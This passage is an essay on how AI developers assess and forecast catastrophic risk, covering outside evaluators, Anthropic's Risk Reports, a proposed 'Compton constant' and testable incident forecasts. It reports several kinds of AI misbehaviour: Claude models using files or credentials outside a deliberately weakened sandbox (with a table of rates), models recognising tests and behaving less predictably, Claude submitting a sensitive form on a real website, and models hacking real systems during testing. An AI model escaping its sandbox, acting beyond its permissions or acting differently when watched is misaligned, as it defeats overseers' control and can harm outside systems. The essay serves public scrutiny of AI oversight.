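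Apollo will have much better access than before, with six people at OpenAI for four months. But the AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. An employee's warning like the one from late May might therefore never reach the public in any detail.

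Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model. In the August report it called unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It gave four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

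The four arguments may fail together, as a reactor's emergency pumps can. If each would miss a serious problem 1 time in 5, independently of the others, all four would miss it only 1 time in 625, but one well-hidden behaviour could cause all four to miss the problem. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but that cannot replace an outside review because the report assesses Claude models.

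In 2025, Max Tegmark and his students proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends with humans losing control. They modeled the proposal on the calculation reported for the Trinity test. Developers would have to state their assumptions to calculate the constant, and if several companies did so, readers could see where they disagreed.

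The main objection is that such a number would have no sound basis. The physicists at Los Alamos could compare how fast hot air gains and loses energy, but no comparable theory predicts what a highly capable AI system will do, and there is no series of past catastrophes to count. A precise number could make a guess look more reliable than it is, and a developer could adjust it to suit a release, as NASA adjusted its limit for turbine blades.

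But a developer that leaves out the number is still guessing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about each model and then decides by "vibes" whether it has crossed a risk threshold, though he thinks the decisions are usually good. He disputes its judgment on AI research. In September Anthropic said its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in its pace of development. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a later internal model, but its upper end is well above the threshold of 2. Publishing the range at least lets readers see how uncertain the judgment is.

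Developers could also forecast smaller events that happen often enough to test their judgment, as Feynman used engine failures on the test stand to estimate the risk of a shuttle flight. Help Net Security reports how often Claude models used files or credentials outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping.

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
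|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic could publish a forecast of the next model's rate before running the test. A good score would still not prove the model safe. Mythos 5.2's outputs showed signs of suspecting a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

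Forecasts of real incidents avoid that problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact, but there are enough of them to test a forecast within months.

The more serious incidents would also have tested forecasts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. If each company had put the chance of this at 1% and the risks had been independent, the chance of all three having such an incident would have been one in a million. The risks were not independent, because the companies use similar methods, but estimates that low would still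 have been very hard to defend afterwards. If a developer's forecasts of break-ins were repeatedly too low, there would be little reason to believe it when it called the risk of a catastrophe "low".
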